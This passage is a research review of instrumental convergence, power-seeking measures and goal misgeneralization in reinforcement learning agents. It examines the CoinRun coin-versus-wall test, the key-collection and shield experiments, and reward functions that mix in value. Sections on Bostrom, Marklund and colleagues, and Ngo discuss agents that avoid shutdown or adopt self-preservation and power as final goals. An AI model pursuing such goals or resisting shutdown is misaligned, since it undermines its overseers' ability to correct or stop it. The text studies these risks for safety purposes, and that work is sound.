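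*Empowerment* measures, without reference to any goal, how much an agent's actions can influence its state *n* steps later. It is the largest possible mutual information between the actions and that state. When moves are deterministic, this is the logarithm of the number of states the agent can reach in *n* steps. Like POWER, it depends on the horizon. In the five-by-five rooms, an agent can reach 22 cells within three steps of the centre of a room, but only 19 from the doorway. Within seven steps, it can reach 40 from the centre and all 51 from the doorway. Turner and colleagues object that the choice of *n* is arbitrary, and that in some environments the result keeps changing between odd and even *n*.

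*IR-VIC*, by Modhe, Chattopadhyay and colleagues, combines empowerment with an information limit. The agent learns options that reliably lead to a wide range of end states, and is penalized when its moves depend on which option it is following. The subgoals are the states where its moves depend heavily on the option despite the penalty. The method doesn't require goals or external reward. In new grid-navigation tasks, its subgoals led to better exploration than those from an earlier method that used goals. The options provide a set of destinations, which replaces the family of goals in Van Dijk and Polani's method.

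### How much convergence can predict

An agent may not pursue something even if it would be useful to have. Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, points out that being a billionaire might help someone achieve their aims, but they may not think it is worth the time it would take to become one. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, draws the same distinction and adds that an agent may pursue something only to a limited degree. Many people seek money, but far fewer would rob a bank for it. Similarly, a doorway may be useful for half of an agent's tasks, but whether the agent should go there now depends on its current goal and how much time and effort the trip would take.

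The answer also depends on what "useful" means. *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence* argues that Bostrom's argument needs an account of what it is to promote a goal. POWER suggests that a state can promote a goal by raising the best reward the agent could get, while betweenness suggests that it can do so by lying on the shortest route to the goal.

Gallow tests the thesis by imagining a superintelligent agent with randomly chosen desires. In a one-off choice between two acts with different expected consequences, the agent is as likely to prefer one as the other. But Gallow finds that the agent is somewhat more likely to choose acts that leave less to chance, to preserve its own desires in many decisions, and to keep more choices for later. *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* disputes the claim about preserving desires, arguing that instrumental rationality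 doesn't require an agent to preserve its goals.

The bias towards later choices resembles the result for the one-way fork. In one of Gallow's examples, the agent is offered a different prize each day, and taking one ends the game. With ten prizes and independent random desires, the first prize is the favourite only one time in ten, so the agent waits nine times out of ten.

But a bias towards more choices can work against survival. In another example, the agent can take a safe option that ends the game, or play a round of Russian roulette with a one-in-six chance of death. If it survives, it faces the same choice again. Gallow finds that, other things being equal, an agent with random desires is more likely to play, because the roulette branch contains more decisions, even though the agent may die before making them.

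Gallow also warns against making the thesis true by definition. If "power" means the ability to pursue one's ends at no cost, then power is useful only in the trivial sense that free birthday candles are. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, defines power without reference to the agent's ends. A situation gives an agent more power if it offers a wider range of *lotteries*, which are probability distributions over final outcomes. If one situation offers all the lotteries of another and more, an agent with random final goals is more likely to choose the first. If the first widens the range in every direction, as extra money or computing power might, the agent will almost certainly choose it.

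Tarsney replies to Gallow that these results are simple but informative. An agent that can widen its range in every direction will accept at least a small risk of a bad outcome to do so, unless it is indifferent between all outcomes. The results also help explain why survival and free information are useful for so many goals. Their main weakness, as Tarsney acknowledges, is that most real choices open up some possibilities and close off others.

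In such cases, no complete ranking of situations by power can reliably predict what an agent with random goals will choose. Tarsney proves this using two situations, which are easiest to compare with four outcomes. In the first, the agent can rule out one outcome, leaving each of the others with probability 1/3. In the second, it can raise one outcome's probability to 1/2, leaving each of the others with 1/6.

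| Agent's preferences | Expected utility of ruling one out | Expected utility of boosting one |
|---|---|---|
| One outcome is bad (0), the rest are good (1) | 1 | 5/6 |
| One outcome is good (1), the rest are bad (0) | 1/3 | 1/2 |

An agent that is easy to please prefers to rule out the bad outcome, while one that is hard to please prefers to make the good outcome more likely. We can't tell which situation gives more useful power without knowing which kind of agent is more common. Weighted betweenness avoids this problem because it takes the probability of each start and goal as an input. It can score every state, but only for the goals those probabilities cover.

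Tarsney makes an exception for absolute power, the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. An agent that maximises expected utility can't be in a better situation, whatever its goals. The two-room grid is a small example if the agent may stop whenever it likes but has at most seven steps. The doorway is then the only cell from which it can reach all 51 cells in time. This gives the agent absolute power over where it ends up, so the doorway is a convergent means for goals about its final position. With a deadline of 14 steps, every cell gives it the same power.

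### Which goals count

Claims about "most goals" also depend on how a model divides the world into states. Thorstad imagines replacing a single shutdown state with Dreamland, a large, inescapable network of harmless states, such as counting sheep. If Dreamland is large enough, the reasoning used to show that most reward functions favour avoiding shutdown now implies that most favour entering Dreamland. Thorstad argues that if we accept this conclusion, designers could remove the danger by offering agents a Dreamland. If we instead reject it because agents would see Dreamland's states as much the same and value them alike, then counting states isn't good evidence about shutdown either.

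The one-way fork has the same weakness. If the single end state on the left is split into ten nearly identical ones, and every end state is equally likely to be the goal, the share of goals on the right falls from 3/4 to 3/13. Betweenness with equal weights falls in the same way. But if a designer knows that a quarter of tasks end on the left and weights the goals accordingly, the split only divides that quarter among the ten states, and the right-hand branch keeps its weighted betweenness of 3/4.

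Thorstad also argues that we learn little about how an agent will behave by permuting its rewards, because it maximises its actual rewards. Turner and colleagues accept that some permutations are more likely than others and that designers usually try to specify a good reward function, but they reply that it may still be hard to find one that doesn't encourage harmful power-seeking. Their theorems apply to optimal policies in finite environments, and they caution that learned policies are rarely optimal.

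*On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (Turner, 2022) extends the results to many *retargetable* decision procedures, which can be directed towards different outcomes by changing a parameter. This answers part of the objection about optimality. But the extended results still count parameter settings, so they don't establish how likely training is to produce each one. Gallow, replying to critics of a similar assumption about random desires, says that the probability distribution over desires is the right thing to object to, but asks critics which distribution they would use instead.

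For discovered subgoals, the designer's task family sets the range of goals. POWER can be computed over the same family. In the small graph with two four-state rooms, suppose every goal is in the first room and γ is 0.9. The doorway's POWER is then 0.925, while every state in the first room has a POWER of 1. If every task also starts in that room, the doorway's weighted betweenness is 0. Both measures can therefore be computed over a narrow family of tasks or a very broad one. A high score over a narrow family doesn't make a state a convergent means in Bostrom's sense, which requires it to help across a wide range of goals and situations.

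Widening the family of tasks changes which subgoals recur. Suppose a robot works equally often in ten buildings, each with one important doorway that half of its tasks there require. Each doorway is then needed in only 5% of the robot's tasks, while every task requires a charged battery, which has no fixed place on any map. A method could find this more general subgoal if it could treat "battery charged" as a condition separate from the robot's location. A charged battery may be just as useful for goals outside the tasks the designers chose, but the method's evidence would come only from those tasks, so it couldn't establish that.

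## Does an agent come to value a discovered subgoal for its own sake?

A robot that has charged its battery before every job might keep charging it when no job needs the power. Agents trained by reinforcement learning sometimes keep pursuing things that used to be useful, and the best-known example is an agent that collects keys it has no use for. No published study appears to have tested this for subgoals that an algorithm discovered, and the design of options gives some reason to expect a different result. The answer depends largely on where the agent stores the subgoal's value.

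### Where the value is kept

In an agent with options, a doorway can have value in three places.

| Where the value sits | What it does | What happens when the goal moves |
|---|---|---|
| The option's pseudo-reward | Trains a policy for getting to the doorway | Nothing, because the route to the doorway is the same |
| The main value function | Estimates how much task reward the agent can expect from the doorway | The estimate is wrong until the agent relearns or recalculates it |
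| The learned objective | Determines what the agent heads for in situations unlike its training | Nothing, unless further training penalises the old behaviour |

The *learned objective* is the hardest to observe. In a neural network, the same weights produce every action, and none of them is labelled as the goal. If the doorway and the reward always go together in training, many objectives would produce the same behaviour. Researchers can tell these objectives apart only when the doorway and the reward are separated.

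In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) show that an agent's learned objective can differ from its stored values. They trained an agent on CoinRun, a video game in which the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When they moved the coin, the agent generally ignored it and ran to the end. The agent had two parts, an actor that chose its moves and a critic that estimated values during training. The critic gave its highest values near the end wall, whether or not a coin was visible. The researchers then made the wall permeable. An actor seeking what the critic valued would have stopped there, but this one had learned to move right, and it went straight through all 114 times it reached the wall.

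### A thirteen-step trip

Suppose an agent is in the west room with the doorway five steps to its east. The goal was in the east room in earlier tasks, but now it is three steps to the agent's west. If the agent calls the doorway option, it walks five steps to the doorway, five steps back and three more to the goal, for a total of 13 steps instead of 3. With γ at 0.9 and a goal worth 1, the direct route is worth 0.9³, or about 0.73, and the trip through the doorway is worth 0.9¹³, or about 0.25. An agent with up-to-date values therefore doesn't call the option.

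The option itself hasn't changed. The doorway is still the goal under its own values, and running the option would still take the agent there. But those values affect the agent's behaviour only while the option is running.

If its values are out of date, however, the agent may still choose the doorway option. Suppose the old goal was seven steps beyond the doorway. The agent's stored estimate for the option is 0.9¹², or about 0.28, while its estimates for going west may still be 0 because it hasn't yet found the new goal. When it reaches the doorway, the stored value there is still 0.48. Discounted over five steps, that gives 0.28 again, so the update changes nothing. The estimate for the option can't fall until the doorway's value does, and the doorway's value can't fall until the agent has gone on to the old goal and found no reward there. If each update moves an estimate a tenth of the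 way to its target, then after seven visits without reward the old goal's value is still nearly half what it was. It falls even more slowly if the neighbouring cells still have high values.

This agent mistakenly expects reward beyond the doorway, so to an observer it would seem attached to the doorway itself. McGovern and Barto's agents that carried over their old state values probably made the same mistake.

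### Cutting the link

A test of whether an agent values a subgoal for its own sake has to remove the link between the subgoal and the reward, and then measure whether the agent still pursues the subgoal and for how long. For the doorway, it could work like this:

1. Train the agent on tasks that require the doorway, and let it discover the option.
2. Move every start and goal into the west room permanently, and let the agent observe where the new goals are.
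3. Count the agent's trips to the doorway, and how many extra steps it takes to make them.
4. Let the agent keep learning, and record how long it takes for these trips to become as rare as trips to an equally distant cell that was never a subgoal.

The comparison cell is needed because an agent that explores at random will sometimes visit the doorway anyway. Measuring the extra steps also matters, because if two routes to the goal are equally short, choosing the one through the doorway shows at most a slight preference.

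How an agent's trips to the doorway end helps show whether it values the doorway for its own sake. If the trips stop as soon as the agent knows where the new goal is, the doorway was only a means. If they fade as the agent corrects its estimates, outdated values can explain them. If the agent keeps going there even though it accurately predicts that the trip will reduce its reward, the doorway has become an end. An agent that has stopped learning can still be tested on whether its trips stop once it knows where the goal is, but it can't correct its estimates, so its trips might come from either outdated values or a learned objective.

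*The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024) separates two questions. The first is whether an agent following the best policy would gain anything by controlling some outcome. The second is why the agent chose the policy it has. Once every goal is in the west room, the answer to the first question is no for the doorway, because being there doesn't help with any of the goals. But an agent might still go to the doorway because it wrongly believes that doing so will help, and it would then be pursuing the doorway as a means to its goals.

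Experiments on discovered options have come close to running this test. McGovern and Barto moved the goal, as did Liu, Machado and colleagues in their work on eigenoptions. Both groups reported how quickly the agent learned the new task, but not how often it kept visiting a subgoal that had become useless.

### Keys without chests

The nearest evidence comes from agents without options. In another experiment, Langosco and colleagues trained an agent in mazes with keys and chests. Opening a chest used up a key and gave a reward, while picking up a key gave none. These mazes had twice as many chests as keys, so every key was useful. The researchers then tested the agent in mazes with twice as many keys as chests, where half the keys were useless.

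The agent routinely collected all the keys before opening the last chests, which delayed its reward. Sometimes it spent the rest of the attempt trying to reach the keys it was already carrying, which the game displayed in the top right corner of the screen. Langosco and colleagues describe its learned objective as collecting as many keys as possible while sometimes visiting chests. They suggest that the agent learned this partly because it encountered keys more often than rewards, which made keys easier to learn from.

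In *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), an agent had to collect apples while monsters chased it. It could pick up shields, and when a monster ran into a shielded agent, the monster and the shield disappeared. Shields were useless once the monsters were gone. In 200-step attempts, an agent trained on only 25-step attempts collected more shields and fewer apples than one trained on 200-step attempts. An agent trained on 100-step attempts behaved almost the same as the one trained on 200-step attempts, because it had encountered situations without monsters during training.

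In both cases the agent had been trained almost entirely in situations where the means was still useful. Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, measured how much contrary experience it takes to prevent the problem. They rebuilt keys and chests as a grid game. Most training levels had 3 keys and 10 chests, while the test levels had 10 keys and 3 chests, so at least seven keys in each test level were useless. They then mixed some levels with surplus keys into training. With ordinary training, the agent kept collecting too many keys until these levels made up about 10% of the total. In a different game, where a mouse had to learn to look for cheese instead of the dish it usually sat on, it was enough for 1% of training levels to have the cheese away from the dish.

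Rare exceptions have little effect on an agent's average reward. Suppose an agent loses a fifth of its reward by collecting surplus keys on levels that have them. If one level in a thousand has surplus keys, collecting them lowers the agent's average reward by only 0.02%. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove a general version of this. Suppose rewards are scaled so that each attempt's total lies between 0 and 1, and training stops at any policy whose average reward is within ε of the best. If the share of levels that separate the means from the end is at most ε, training can stop at a policy that pursues only the means.

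They address this by training the agent on the levels where it falls furthest short of the best possible reward, a shortfall known as *regret*. An agent that collects useless keys has high regret on levels with surplus keys, so it trains on more of those levels. When the researchers supplied the exact best reward for each level, the most flexible version of their method prevented the problem even when only one underlying training level in 100,000 had surplus keys. When the method had to estimate the best reward from the agent's own past results, it did worse than ordinary training in the keys-and-chests task. The agent rarely earned high rewards on levels with few chests, so the method underestimated its regret there.

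These experiments show that a means can become part of what an agent aims for. They don't show how well that aim would persist with further learning, because the researchers tested agents that had stopped learning. The keys were also still partly linked to reward, since the agent needed some of them. The researchers had put the keys in the game as visible objects, so the agent didn't have to discover them as subgoals.

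### After training on a new goal

Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, studied what remains of an old goal after further training on a new one. Their agents navigated small mazes, each containing an object with a particular colour and shape, such as a red cross. The agent got a reward for reaching the object and a small penalty for every other step. Some agents trained on one object, and others trained on one object for 3 million steps and then on another for 3 million more. Brown and Young then put each agent in mazes with two objects and recorded which one it reached first.

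The agents' choices were fairly consistent. When the researchers gave every object a single score, the scores predicted which of two objects an agent would reach more often in about 90% of held-out pairs. After the second stage of training, the agents still favoured features of the first goal, even those the second goal lacked. When the two goals shared a feature, such as shape, the agents valued it more than if it had appeared only in the second stage, and they valued the second goal's new feature much less than they would have without the shared one. Reversing the order of the two stages could change an agent's final preferences considerably.

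Of these experiments, this one comes closest to measuring how long an old value lasts, but it is a lenient test. In the training runs behind these findings, each maze held only one object, so during the second stage the agent never saw its old goal next to the new one and never lost reward by going to the old one. Its preference survived because nothing in the training opposed it. In the two rooms, this would be like removing the doorway, training the agent on new tasks, and then putting the doorway back.

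The objects had also been goals with their own rewards, whereas a doorway normally gives no reward. The finding about shared features may still be relevant to subgoals that recur across tasks, because a feature that was present whenever the agent succeeded became more important to it than the features that distinguished the tasks. Brown and Young didn't test whether this also happens with a state the agent only passes through on its way to the reward.

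### A language model and a useless key

In an experiment by Arghal and colleagues that applies part of the test, a language model sometimes fetched a key although there was no door. The model could see the whole grid at every step, so it didn't need to explore to find out that there was no door. Its detours towards the key did little harm, and it still reached the goal in 98.9% of attempts. In the grid with two equally short routes, picking up the key added no steps.

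The experiment couldn't measure whether the model would give up the habit with experience, because each grid had only one key and the model's weights didn't change between attempts. Arghal and colleagues suspect that the model's association of keys with progress came from earlier training. If so, the model hadn't discovered the subgoal in a family of tasks. The experiment also didn't include an equally noticeable object without that association, such as a spoon, so it couldn't show how much of the effect depended on the object being a key.

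### When the subgoal gets into the reward

An agent can also treat a means as an end because its designers accidentally reward it for doing so. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) analyses agents whose reward function mixes the true reward with the value function, so the agent gets some reward for reaching a state merely because it is a good place from which to reach a reward.

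Their example has three states. The agent spends most of its time in a common state with a reward of 0. When it tries to move on, it succeeds with a small probability ε and arrives at the instrumental goal, where each step has a reward of −1. From there it can stay or move to the terminal goal, which has a large reward *M* and sends it back to the common state. The best policy is always to move, and the average reward per step is then

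$$r_*=\frac{\varepsilon(M-1)}{1+2\varepsilon}.$$

If *M* is 100 and ε is 0.01, this is about 0.97. The table gives each state's true reward and how much its value exceeds the common state's.

| State | True reward | Value above the common state |
|---|---|---|
| Common state | 0 | 0 |
| Instrumental goal | −1 | 97.1 |
| Terminal goal | 100 | 99.0 |

The instrumental goal has almost the same value as the terminal goal because the agent can go from one to the other in a single step. If the agent's reward function is 97% true reward and 3% value, the instrumental goal's reward rises from −1 to about 1.9, while the terminal goal's reward stays close to 100. Under this mixed reward, an agent that always moves earns an average of about 1.0 per step, while an agent that stays at the instrumental goal forever earns 1.9. Staying is therefore the best policy under the mixed reward, even though its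 true reward is −1 per step, the lowest possible. Marklund and colleagues prove that the same thing happens with any share of value in the mixture, however small, if *M* is large enough and ε is small enough.

They identify two conditions that make an environment vulnerable. The agent can't return often to the states with high reward, and it can return often to some state with high value but low reward. The two-room task meets both, because an attempt ends at the goal, while the agent can stay in the doorway indefinitely by walking into the door frame. Suppose the goal is seven steps away and gives a reward of 1, γ is 0.9, and a designer adds a bonus of 0.06 for every action taken in the doorway. Leaving for the goal is worth 0.06 + 0.48 = 0.54, and staying forever is worth 0.06/(1 − 0.9) = 0.60, so a bonus of 6% of the goal's reward is enough to keep the agent in the doorway.

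Designers can avoid this by offsetting the bonus with a later penalty. Marklund and colleagues cite a 1999 method by Ng, Harada and Russell that adds rewards without changing which policies are best. In its standard form, the added reward for moving from state *s* to state *s′* is γΦ(*s′*) − Φ(*s*), where γ is the discount factor and Φ assigns a number to each state. Suppose γ is 0.9, and Φ is 1 at the doorway and 0 elsewhere. The agent gets 0.9 for entering and −1 for leaving on the next step, which is worth −0.9 after discounting. The total is 0 however long the agent stays before leaving.

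The mixture can also arise when nobody intends to reward a subgoal. Some systems learn a reward function by asking people which of two short clips of behaviour they prefer. A person may prefer the clip in which the agent reaches the doorway because later reward seems likely from there, but the standard method assumes that people judge only the reward within the clip. Marklund and colleagues show that the learned reward equals the value function plus a constant if the clips are single moves from the same state, people judge them by reward plus future value, and there is unlimited data. They point to an agent that Ibarz and colleagues trained in 2018 on the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* with a learned reward function. The agent had to climb a ladder on its way to a key, but it stayed on the top rung indefinitely.

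Marklund and colleagues also apply the idea to an agent whose designers want it to shut itself down. If the learned reward also gives credit for steps towards shutdown, the agent may get more reward by staying on and repeating those steps. In Bostrom's argument, by contrast, an agent stays on only as a means to its final goal.

An ordinary agent with options avoids this by keeping the pseudo-reward separate from the reward it uses to choose among options. The reward-respecting options of Sutton, Machado and colleagues also maintain this separation, because their bonus counts only while the agent is training the option.

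### Separate signals in the brain

Neuroscientists have looked for a similar separation in people. In *Divide and Conquer*, Diuk, Schapiro and colleagues (2013) point out that an agent that confused pseudo-reward with ordinary reward could get stuck pursuing subgoals unrelated to its main goal. They review two brain-imaging experiments that tested for *prediction errors*, signals that drive learning when things turn out better or worse than expected.

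In a study by Ribas-Fernandes and colleagues, 30 people steered an on-screen truck to pick up a package and deliver it to a house. On a third of the trials, the package jumped to a place that was further from the truck but left the total distance to the house unchanged. An agent that cared only about the delivery would therefore have no reason to respond, but one with a pseudo-reward for reaching the package should register a setback. The researchers found activity matching such a setback in the dorsal anterior cingulate cortex and the habenula, which earlier work had linked to reduced dopamine activity.

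The second experiment tested whether the brain can handle two prediction errors at once. Twenty-eight people chose between two casinos and then played two of the four slot machines inside. They won 10 cents if their points reached a target and lost 10 cents otherwise. The second machine's result also determined whether they won at the casino. The two outcomes could conflict, for example when a player got fewer points than expected from the machine but still reached the target. Activity in the ventral striatum, an area involved in learning from reward, correlated with both prediction errors.

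These results fit the idea that people track progress towards a subgoal separately from progress towards the main goal, but they don't show that people want to reach the subgoal for its own sake. A direct test would offer a choice between two packages with the same total distance, such as one 4 steps away and 8 from the house, and another 8 steps away and 4 from the house. Someone who cared only about the delivery would be indifferent, while someone who also valued picking up the package would prefer the nearer one. Diuk and colleagues don't report such a test. Every delivery also required picking up the package, so the experiment never separated the subgoal from the reward.

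### Are the most reusable subgoals the likeliest to become ends?

In the post *distinguishing claims about training vs deployment*, Ngo describes two ways training could produce an agent that pursues convergent goals such as self-preservation. The agent might learn some other final goal and work out that staying in existence would help achieve it. Or training might make self-preservation itself one of the agent's final goals. In the second case, the agent doesn't need to understand why self-preservation is useful. Training would reinforce the goal as long as agents that had it scored better. Ngo predicts that agents trained on difficult objectives in rich environments will come to have self-preservation, resources, knowledge and power as final goals, plausibly for many of the same reasons humans did.

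By the same reasoning, the subgoals that recur in most tasks should be the most likely to become ends, because training has little opportunity to discourage them. Suppose an agent always goes to the doorway first, and this wastes ten steps on every task that doesn't need it. The habit adds an average of five steps per task if half the tasks need the doorway, but only a tenth of a step if 99% do. Tasks that don't need the doorway would distinguish valuing it as a means from valuing it as an end, but they become rarer as the subgoal becomes more reusable. If every goal lies beyond the doorway, the agent can head there without checking its goal, as in Van Dijk and Polani's analysis.

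Three other findings fit this view, though none tests it directly. Brown and Young's agents gave extra weight to features that their two goals shared. Li and McClelland's transformers favoured busy states most strongly early in training, before they had learned the exceptions. Langosco and colleagues cite earlier work in which agents with limited experience or computing power often earned more true reward when trained on a substitute for it. Treating a useful means as an end can therefore be a good shortcut for an agent that can't work everything out.

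This argument supports only one form of valuing a doorway for its own sake, in which the agent always visits the doorway and then carries on with its task. An agent with this habit loses little when nearly every task requires going through the doorway. If it refused to leave, it would fail all of those tasks, and training would soon correct it. Reuse therefore favours the key collector's behaviour over that of the agent on the ladder, which stayed where it was because it received reward for staying.

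On the opposing view, options make this kind of attachment less likely. Once the agent has stored the route to the doorway in an option, it doesn't need to value the doorway highly to remember how to get there. When the goal moves, it can correct its estimate of the option's value and leave the option unchanged. In the thirteen-step example, that correction is enough to make the agent stop using the option. An agent with a single network doesn't store the route and its value separately, so to stop going to the doorway, it may have to change some of the weights that encode how to get there.

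That argument is convincing for the pseudo-reward, which affects only the option's policy, but it doesn't cover the part of the agent that chooses among options. In a large environment, the chooser is usually a neural network too, and it learns from the same family of tasks. If 99 tasks in 100 begin with the doorway option, the chooser can learn to call that option at the start of every task without checking where the goal is. The agent would then make the thirteen-step trip even though the pseudo-reward had never entered the chooser's reward. The keys-and-chests agents suggest that this could happen, since they also learned from the correct reward and still pursued keys, which were only a means to it.

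Options could make the habit easier to learn. Without an option, an agent with a useless preference for the doorway has to act on it at each of the five steps, and training has a chance to change its behaviour at each one, whereas an option reduces the detour to a single decision. But the agent then also has only one estimate to correct, and a single update can account for the reward lost over the whole trip. Which effect is stronger probably depends on how often training includes tasks where the option is a mistake.

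Ngo also limits the prediction: agents can acquire final goals only from what their training environments reward, so an agent that couldn't improve itself in training wouldn't acquire self-improvement as a final goal. The training process can also reinforce a behaviour only after the agent has tried it. A doorway in one building meets both conditions, but an agent that values that doorway can't apply the preference in another building unless its network has learned something more general, such as heading for doorways. A charged battery is useful in every building. If a robot's chooser has learned to call its charging option at the start of every job, it could bring that habit to jobs its designers never considered.
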